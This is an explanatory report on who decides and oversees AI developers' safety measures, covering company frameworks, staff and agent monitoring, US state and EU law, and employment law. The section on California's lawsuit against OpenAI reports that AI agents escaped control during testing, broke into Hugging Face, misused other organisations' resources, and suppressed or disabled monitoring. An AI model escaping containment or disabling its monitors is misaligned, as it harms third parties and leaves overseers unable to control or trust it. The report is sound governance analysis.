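| OpenAI | Internal safety teams | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Leadership, on the group's advice | Request summaries; report breaches |
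| Anthropic | Internal experts | Colleagues, and sometimes outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; Board and Trust too in marginal-risk cases | The Board, under company law | The Board, after consulting the Trust | Give feedback; read reports; report breaches |
| Google DeepMind | Internal teams, with outside experts as needed | A governance body | The same body, not firmly identified | Not named | Not named | No role described |
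| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Not named | Not named | No role described |
| Microsoft | Internal teams | AI governance staff | Executive officers or delegates | The board has oversight | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes | Report concerns |
| xAI | Internal teams | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Report breaches |

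### Screening and monitoring of staff

The frameworks describe in some detail who approves a model, which is the subject of measure A. They give much less detail on who approves measure B, the monitor on coding agents, and measure C, the log of access to model weights, even though the companies plan to use both.

Under the insider-threat clause of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly, and monitors internal activity for anomalies that might point to a risk. It also keeps detailed logs of access to unreleased weights and requires several people to approve that access. For any model that reaches the High threshold, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to record and review staff access "for detection and investigative purposes" and to have on-call staff watch security logs around the clock. OpenAI's published rules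 therefore already require something like measure C. They include a version of measure B only as an illustration, in which OpenAI could log every action an agent takes in a database that nobody can edit and search it for signs of harm.

Anthropic plans to go further, to a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and has AI models analyse them. The models would look for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, which Anthropic uses to mean its AI systems as well as its people. Such a system would combine measures B and C, so the company might read a coding session to check on the employee as well as the agent.

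This is a considerable change from May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard then had to stop. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that those few added little to the risks the standard addressed. Its 2024 security plans, which it described as non-binding and still publishes on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), did include a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks, decoys such as fake model weights, and an Executive Risk Council to oversee security.

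In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that once AI can automate research, a developer will probably need controls or monitoring strong enough to stop anyone inside the company, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, from getting round its rules on using the models. Engineers might find monitoring fairer and easier to accept if it also recorded what their bosses did. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if its competitors don't.

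Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's two documents and the 2025 frameworks of the other four developers do not mention consulting employees before the company screens them, logs their access or reads their agent sessions. An Anthropic employee could perhaps use the feedback process for Risk Reports to argue that a monitor missed dangerous behaviour, since the reports cover monitoring. That process is meant for finding weaknesses in risk analysis, so it would be less suited to an objection that the monitor read too many private messages.

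OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents also don't limit the use of monitoring records in disciplinary cases or set a deadline for deleting them. An employee who read only the safety framework would know to expect monitoring but would learn almost nothing about its terms. Limits on using and keeping the records may exist in staff handbooks or privacy notices, where they would more usually appear.

### Channels for reporting a breach

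Employees have a clearer role once they believe the company has broken its own rules. Anthropic's policy lets staff report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own name. They can choose between recipients, who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a Board member. Without this choice, the officer, who runs and interprets the policy, would be judging complaints about their own work.

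Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, document its findings and protect the people who make them from retaliation. The Board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

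A separate noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy contains the working rules. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, found that an earlier version used an outside tool, NAVEX, for anonymous reports and appeared to cover research partners and evaluation organisations as well as employees. Anthropic introduced a revised version internally in February 2026 and published it in March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This could help someone who has noticed a skipped test but is not sure it counts and does not want to accuse a colleague.

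AIWI points out that Anthropic's channel covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, not misconduct in general. An employee who thought management had introduced measure B unfairly would have no breach to report, because the policy contains no promise to consult anyone. OpenAI's wording is a little wider, since any employee can use its Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework or a concern about how the company is implementing it. In their 2025 frameworks, Microsoft and xAI also promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Some AI statutes also give whistleblowers legal protection that does not depend on a company's goodwill.

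### The case for an internal audit function

Banks and other large companies often organise risk management in three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, maintains the best-known version of this model. Managers who run the business form the first line and deal with the risks their work creates. Risk and compliance specialists form the second, setting standards and challenging the managers. Internal audit, the third, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board independently of management.

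At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that train and release models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits the second line fairly well, since it reviews others' work and advises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to place because the officer oversees the policy, as a second-line specialist would, but also approves deployments with the chief executive, and so is partly responsible for the decisions under review.

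The third line is mostly missing from both companies' frameworks. Anthropic's yearly procedural review partly fills this role, but an outside party conducts it, and the policy does not specify that the reviewer reports to the Board. OpenAI requires independent audits of its security controls, and its legal department contributes to a yearly assessment of whether the Frontier Governance Framework is adequate. Neither is an audit of how leadership treats the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Microsoft stands out among the six because it placed its framework under its existing internal audit and board oversight.

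Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that these companies should adopt the third line. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, and the risks are hard to assess, so a board that hears only from management may misjudge how well the company is managing them. Internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate account and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it only helps if the auditors can recognise bad practices. The shortage of people who understand both auditing and frontier models makes the last problem serious.

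His argument is mainly about protecting the public from dangerous models, but an audit function could also help employees. An auditor could check who had opened the records from measure B, whether a manager had used them to judge someone's performance, and whether the log in measure C covered executives. Those checks need much less AI expertise than judging the quality of a biological weapons test. They would make it harder for management to break any promises it had made, but would not give employees a say in the rules.

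### What a published policy cannot prove

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for publishing them. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. People who had read only the policy would not have known about the lapses until Anthropic chose to disclose them.

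OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows a more serious gap. Its published list of possible safeguards already included AI monitors for agents, but monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule about who approves a release would not have helped with that mistake. OpenAI then required a new form of monitoring whenever it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which takes roughly 20% more computing. Management was able to impose this requirement before it had finished rewriting the framework.

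The people and teams behind a framework can change too. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in separate areas now hold those responsibilities. That arrangement may work well, but an outsider could not have learned of it from the April 2025 framework.

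The insider-threat clause is open to similar doubt. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had complained to senior leaders and the board about weak controls since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some thought management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's recent actions showed that its security programme was working, because it had identified risks and responded to them. Neither the arrest nor the framework's promise to monitor for anomalies is enough to show whether the programme was strong or responded late.

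A framework can also understate what a company does. Managers might discuss a new monitor with the engineers who will use it, change the design after complaints and never mention this in a public document. The frameworks do not mention consultation, which is good evidence that the companies have not promised it but only weak evidence that it never happens. Better evidence would be the internal feedback on a Risk Report and the executives' reasons for rejecting it, or a record of how often OpenAI's leadership did not follow the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Anthropic's yearly reviewer could supply some of this, but Anthropic has not committed in its policy to publishing the review.

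## What AI laws and public pledges require, and whom they put in charge

Developers can revise their safety frameworks, but since 2025 the law has required some of what those frameworks cover. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require a company to publish its own policy on catastrophic risks and follow it. A developer that ran no safety evaluations would break European law regardless of its own policy. In California, skipping a test would break the law if the developer had committed to that test in its published framework, but perhaps not otherwise.

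New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains. The two state laws therefore share much of their wording. The table gives the basic terms of all three laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
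| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | Presumed to be covered above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
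| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |

Only the European fine is large enough to matter much to a leading developer's finances. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, 3% is $600 million.

### California: a company must follow its own policy

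SB 53 is milder than earlier bills. California's governor vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would also have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI.

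California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

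The statute requires every large developer's framework to include something like measure A, the compulsory test before release. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or a result that would bar a release, so management decides how demanding the measure is. A company could set its risk thresholds so high that no model ever reached them, provided it published the thresholds and applied them honestly.

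Once the company has published a commitment, though, the attorney general can enforce it. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to keep detailed logs of access to unreleased weights (measure C). SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover how it protects those weights from insiders as well as outsiders, and penalises a developer that doesn't comply with its own framework. An OpenAI manager could now truthfully tell staff that the law requires the logs, although the specific requirement comes from OpenAI's own framework.

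The rules that bear on measure B, the monitor on coding agents, are similar but looser. A framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An AI monitor on employees' sessions is an obvious way to handle these risks, but a company could choose another.

Management can also change the framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Having to publish the change may embarrass a company into keeping a promise. However, SB 53 does not require companies to keep commitments such as Anthropic's original commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026, when the law was already in force.

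SB 53 lets the company choose its internal decision-maker. A framework must describe "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its procedures, but the statute doesn't require a safety officer, a committee or a board vote.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", a narrow category that covers deaths or injuries caused by theft of weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring. It is doubtful whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face qualifies, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the escape happened during a test of hacking ability.

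### New York: a more active regulator

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's list of topics for a framework almost word for word. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while a California framework must describe how the company "approaches" it. New York's wording might make vague frameworks harder to defend.

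New York also gives its regulator more powers and resources than California does. The Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, and developers need its agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Large developers must register, disclose their main owners and share the cost of supervision. Governor Kathy Hochul has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the regulator review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the centre gets enough access and expertise, companies may find it harder to get away with a weak framework in New York than in California.

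National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so it can apply to a developer based in San Francisco. Like SB 53, it doesn't name anyone inside the company who must approve a release.

Federal policy may still weaken both laws. Davis Polk notes that a December 2025 executive order raised the prospect of federal lawsuits against states over their AI laws. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

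### The European Union: a duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The provider (the company that puts the model on the European market) must evaluate each model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. No chief executive can waive these duties, so a version of measure A is compulsory for any such model on sale in Europe. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

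Article 55 does not specify who inside the company reviews the results or how bad they must be to stop a release. Independent experts worked out much of that detail in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies must show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

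The Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control over a model

A signatory must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and may proceed with a model only if the model meets them. But the signatory writes these criteria itself, so even in Europe, management keeps much of its discretion over what counts as safe enough. The signatory must also send the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.

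The chapter goes much further than the American laws in assigning internal roles. It separates four responsibilities and presumes that a company has allocated them properly if it follows this pattern. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk. The executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one executive who does not run those activities supports and monitors them. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the system works.

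This arrangement resembles the three lines model that Jonas Schuett wants developers to adopt, with the board above it. Companies can depart from it if another arrangement suits their structure, so an internal audit function is not strictly compulsory in Europe. But a company would still struggle to show that it had followed the Code if it left every safety decision to an executive who was trying to launch the product quickly.

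The chapter also covers staff monitoring. Its security measures include background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, monitoring of the devices that store them, and alerts when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device. These measures are very close to measure C. A signatory may use different safeguards if they protect the weights equally well.

European law is less certain on measure B. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, yet Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development. A monitor on employees who use an unreleased model to write code could fall under either the exemption or Article 55. Under the AI Act, a developer can install such a monitor without resolving this question, but a regulator would need to resolve it before requiring one.

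### When outsiders must test the model

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how much they were involved in assessing each new model. Neither law requires it to hire any. A developer could presumably say in its framework that it uses outside evaluators only when it sees a need. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring independent safety compliance audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers.

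California has since passed laws that support outside testing but don't require it. In September the governor signed a law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), that has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The law expressly does not require developers to use one. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, which gives companies a modest reason to pay for one. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a bill to create a state registry of AI auditors.

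In Europe, the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or the company searched early and found no suitable evaluator. Companies could often qualify for the second exception, because few organisations can test a frontier model properly. A company that relies on it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

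### What employees can report

SB 53 gives employees much stronger rights to report danger than to influence how the company prevents it. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the statute's rules on frameworks, reports and honest statements.

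If a security engineer at a large developer learned that managers had switched off a monitor the company had promised in its published framework, the engineer could report this as a breach of SB 53, and the company could not lawfully punish the engineer for doing so. If the company dismissed the engineer and a court found that the report had contributed to the decision, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The engineer could also ask for a temporary order before the case ended, and the judge would have to consider whether the dismissal might deter colleagues from reporting.

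SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except that an officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive the disclosure about themselves. Anthropic's own policy already promised its board quarterly updates on reports. SB 53 makes a version of that promise a legal duty, which a company can't remove by changing its policy.

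SB 53's whistleblower protections have considerable limits. They don't cover a product designer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside SB 53's coverage when they report legal violations. SB 53's list of protected disclosures also doesn't include reports to journalists. The law probably wouldn't protect an engineer who objected that measure B involved reading too many private messages, because intrusive monitoring isn't a catastrophic risk and doesn't breach the developer's framework if the framework never promised to limit it.

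The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. New York's labour law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to the public, but unlike California's law, it doesn't require an anonymous reporting channel or regular reports to directors.

The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive bans retaliation and protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. The AI Office has had its own anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The directive may do less for an engineer in San Francisco who reports a breach to EU authorities, since an American employer might argue that European employment protections don't cover the job. Signatories to the Code partly address this by undertaking not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information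 about systemic risks.

None of these laws gives employees a say in how a company designs its evaluations or monitors. The Code comes closest. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include staff being able to challenge decisions about systemic risk and saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, but management could meet both and still reject every objection. A separate part of the AI Act requires only that some employers inform workers about high-risk AI at work.

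SB 813 involves some AI company employees in writing standards at the state level. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, and it may consult labour organisations, among others. Engineers in these groups could influence the criteria for approving outside auditors. However, the statute doesn't make them representatives of anyone at their workplace, and the groups have no authority over a company's internal monitoring.

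### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, president Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and the chief executives of the other four signed for their companies.

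Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
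4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

On paper, the accord is stricter than SB 53 or the RAISE Act in two respects: it calls for outside evaluation and puts a board committee at the top. The first layer plainly covers measure A and could include measure B. The second layer could supply some of the internal audit that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks mostly lack. As reported, the accord has employees operate and check the controls but provides no procedure for consulting those employees.

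The accord's weakness is that nobody has to comply. Business Standard points out that it creates no statutory duty, appoints no common auditor and does not specify how to test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows that legislation may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In November, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that some federal legislators were proposing compulsory independent security audits.

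Signing might still carry some legal risk. If a company told the public that it had all four layers in place when it didn't, a state could accuse it of deceiving consumers. California is now using a similar argument against OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in San Francisco the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

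Bonta alleges that OpenAI evaluated its models dangerously, not that it failed to evaluate them. He says it tested models it knew to be hazardous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes the protections in its public models when it experiments with and trains new ones. That allegation is weaker than it first appears, because evaluators learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But removing those protections makes containment and monitoring more important, and the complaint's allegations about those are more damaging.

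Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The company learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and says the company's assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled the public.

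OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) makes clear that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. California's complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Attorney General Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that is right, having monitoring in place isn't enough, because the monitor also has to withstand the agents it watches.

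The suit rests on California's law against unfair competition, which covers misleading business statements, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community. Neither claim depends on whether the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. It also wants a court order requiring the company to develop and test its models safely, which could matter more than the money.

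OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand misaligned behaviour since the incident, had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and would keep working with the attorney general's office. Other developers have disclosed similar escapes, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies.

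No court has ruled on any of this. If the state wins the order it wants, a judge could specify how OpenAI must contain and monitor its tests, and neither the chief executive nor the Foundation's safety committee could waive the requirement.

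## What employers may impose under American and British employment law

Under American and British employment and privacy law, an employer whose staff have no union can usually introduce all three example measures without anyone's agreement. It often has to tell staff about monitoring, and in Britain it should usually ask for their views first. An American union can make the employer negotiate over some kinds of monitoring, but a British union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure can require negotiation only over pay, hours and holidays.

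| | US, no union | US, recognised union | Britain, no union | Britain, statutory recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A: test before release | Management decides | Management decides, but bargains over effects on jobs and hours | Management decides | Management decides |
| Measure B: monitor on coding agents | Management decides; some states require notice | Contested | Management decides, but should usually seek workers' views | The same; the union can give those views |
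| Measure C: log of access to weights | Management decides; some states require notice | Management probably has to bargain first | As for measure B | As for measure B |

### American workplaces without a union

In almost every American state, employment is "at will" unless a contract provides otherwise, meaning either side can end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. An employer can therefore attach new conditions to staying in the job. If an engineer refused to use a coding agent because an AI model would read the sessions, the company could dismiss them. The law forbids dismissal for reasons such as race or whistleblowing, but it does not protect one person's dislike of a monitor. Measure A is simpler still because nobody has an employment right to see a product released on schedule.

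A few American states require notice of monitoring. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Employers Must Notify Employees of Monitoring or Interception of Email* (2021) describes a New York law, in force since May 2022, that requires private employers who monitor phone calls, email or internet use to give new employees written notice. The law also confirms employers' right to monitor. Employees must acknowledge the notice, and the maximum penalty for a first offence is $500, according to Purushotham's *New Law Requires Private Employers in New York to Notify Employees* (2022). Connecticut and Delaware have similar statutes (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts Employee Monitoring Notification Law*).

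New York's notice need only tell employees that the employer may monitor their communications at any time and by any lawful means. If an employee signed that notice in 2023 and a model began reading their agent sessions in 2026, the employer would probably have complied, even though the notice did not mention the model. The law exempts some systems that protect a network without targeting a particular person, but measure C probably would not qualify, because its purpose is to show whose account is copying the weights.

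California protects privacy more strongly. *Workplace surveillance*, a California Legislature bill analysis, describes privacy as a "personal and fundamental right" under the state constitution, and the right binds private employers as well as the state. But courts weigh an intrusion against the employer's reasons for it, and an employee who has read a clear monitoring policy can't reasonably expect much privacy on a company system. California's consumer privacy statute, which has fully covered employees' data since 2023, also requires larger companies to tell staff what data they collect, why, and how long they intend to keep it. For measure B, this notice is much more useful to an employee than New York's general warning.

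In September 2026 California enacted AB 1883, which bans workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer a person's emotional state and sets penalties of up to $500 per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027. It should not affect Measure B, which monitors agents for misbehavior. It would matter if a developer used the same monitor to look for resentment or anxiety in employees as a sign of insider risk.

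Lawyers describe AB 1883's safety exemption differently. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) says the law exempts surveillance tools that ensure safety, but that the exemption's scope is an open question. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* (2026) interprets it more narrowly, as allowing employers to use tools for safety only if the law does not ban those tools. Under that interpretation, a developer could not justify inferring its engineers' moods by citing the risk of stolen model weights.

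The other relevant law, SB 947, regulates discipline from July 2027. For example, the monitor might flag a session in which an engineer seems to have told an agent to get round a restriction. Before the company can dismiss the engineer primarily because of that flag, a person must corroborate it, for instance by reading the transcript or interviewing witnesses. The company must then tell the engineer in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, and the engineer can ask for a description of the data it used. A bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would also have required employers, in most cases, to give notice before using such a system. SB 947 lets employees contest a result but gives them no part in deciding whether to install the monitor.

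### What an American union can bargain over

Once a union represents a group of employees, the National Labor Relations Act requires the employer to bargain with it over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Before changing any of these, the employer must give the union notice and a real chance to negotiate. If the talks reach an impasse, the employer may generally impose its final offer. The union cannot veto a measure, but it can delay it, seek concessions in return for accepting it, or call a strike.

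The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *First National Maintenance* (1981) why many business decisions fall outside the duty to bargain with a union. A cleaning company had ended an unprofitable contract with a nursing home and dismissed about 35 people who worked there, without talking to their new union. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the decision's effects on the workers, but not over the decision itself. It also said that choices about "product type and design" affect employment only indirectly, while work rules and production quotas are almost entirely about the relationship between employer and employee.

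Measure A looks like a product decision, so a union could not insist on bargaining over which dangerous abilities to test for or what score should stop a release. But it could bargain over the consequences if the tests put its members on weekend shifts or a failed test led to layoffs.

The Court's earlier decision in *Fibreboard* (1964) limits management's freedom here. Largely to save on labour costs, a manufacturer had replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. The Court required bargaining because the change did not alter the company's basic operation. An AI developer that replaced its unionised testers with a cheaper outside firm could face the same argument, even though it was free to decide that its models needed testing.

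#### Hidden cameras, drug tests and access logs

Monitoring workers is different because it can lead to their dismissal. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that applies the National Labor Relations Act, held that an employer must bargain before installing hidden cameras. It found that such cameras, like drug tests and lie detectors, had serious implications for job security and were not fundamental to the direction of the business.

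The Seventh Circuit upheld that reasoning in *National Steel Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (2003). National Steel had hidden a camera in a manager's office to find out who was using it at night, and dismissed an employee for making long-distance calls. When the unions asked about other hidden cameras, the company refused to provide any information, arguing that disclosure would defeat the cameras' purpose. The court answered that the two sides could negotiate a confidentiality agreement. The company had to bargain over its use of cameras, but it did not have to give them up or publish their locations.

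The same compromise would suit measure C. A developer could discuss who reads the access log, how long the company keeps it and what happens after an alert, without revealing the pattern of copying that triggers one. The developer might argue that protecting the weights is central to its business, which is a stronger argument than National Steel's concern about its telephone bill. But the log still records individual workers and can lead to their dismissal, so introducing one would probably require bargaining. A log already running when the union arrived would normally stay in place, and the duty to bargain would apply to significant changes.

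In *Johnson-Bateman* (1989), the NLRB held that an employer had to bargain with its union before requiring drug tests, even though their contract let the company make new rules unilaterally (VanHofwegen, *Johnson-Bateman Co. v. International Association of Machinists*). The duty covers tests of current employees but not of job applicants, whom the National Labor Relations Act does not count as employees (Oswald, Harrison and Woerner, *Drug Testing*, 1992). If the same distinction applies to security checks, a developer could screen recruits without bargaining but would have to bargain before rescreening its staff. The duty also covers how an employer conducts the tests, what it uses the results for and how severely it punishes a positive one (Casey, *Drug Testing in a Unionized Environment*, 1988), and the equivalent details of monitoring may matter more to an engineer than whether the developer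 keeps logs at all.

#### The harder case of coding agents

Management's best argument on measure B comes from *Quazite* (1994), where the employer had no duty to bargain over a camera that recorded workers. The Seventh Circuit distinguished that case from National Steel's because the employer had installed the camera only to observe a faulty alarm wire, not to watch employees. A developer could likewise say that it monitors the agent and sees the employee's messages only because the agent received them. It could add that checking its own models for dangerous behaviour is part of designing the product.

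A union would respond by citing the NLRB's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC* (2024), which involved a system very similar to measure B. A waste company decided to put cameras facing the driver and the road in its 400 trucks. The system recorded continuously but permanently kept only the 10 seconds before and 5 seconds after an event such as hard braking. An outside reviewer then looked for behaviour such as texting, and the company decided whether to coach or discipline the driver. The company's safety manager drafted a reply to the union saying that "bargaining at the expense of safety cannot be a starting point", which was crossed out but still legible. The NLRB nevertheless ruled that the company should have bargained before announcing the cameras to its unionised drivers, who used only five or six of the trucks.

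*Endurance* also matters because the company did not hide the cameras. McNees' *More on Workplace Surveillance* (2022) had noted that *Colgate-Palmolive*, which concerned covert cameras, left open whether an employer must bargain over visible ones. A developer that told everyone about measure B could not safely assume that doing so had removed its duty to bargain.

The result may depend on what the company does with the records. The trucks are a close comparison if a manager can use a flagged session to discipline an engineer, but the alarm wire is a better one if the system hides names and the company rules out disciplinary use. A developer therefore has a reason to restrict measure B from the start, although a binding promise about discipline is much of what a union would seek in bargaining.

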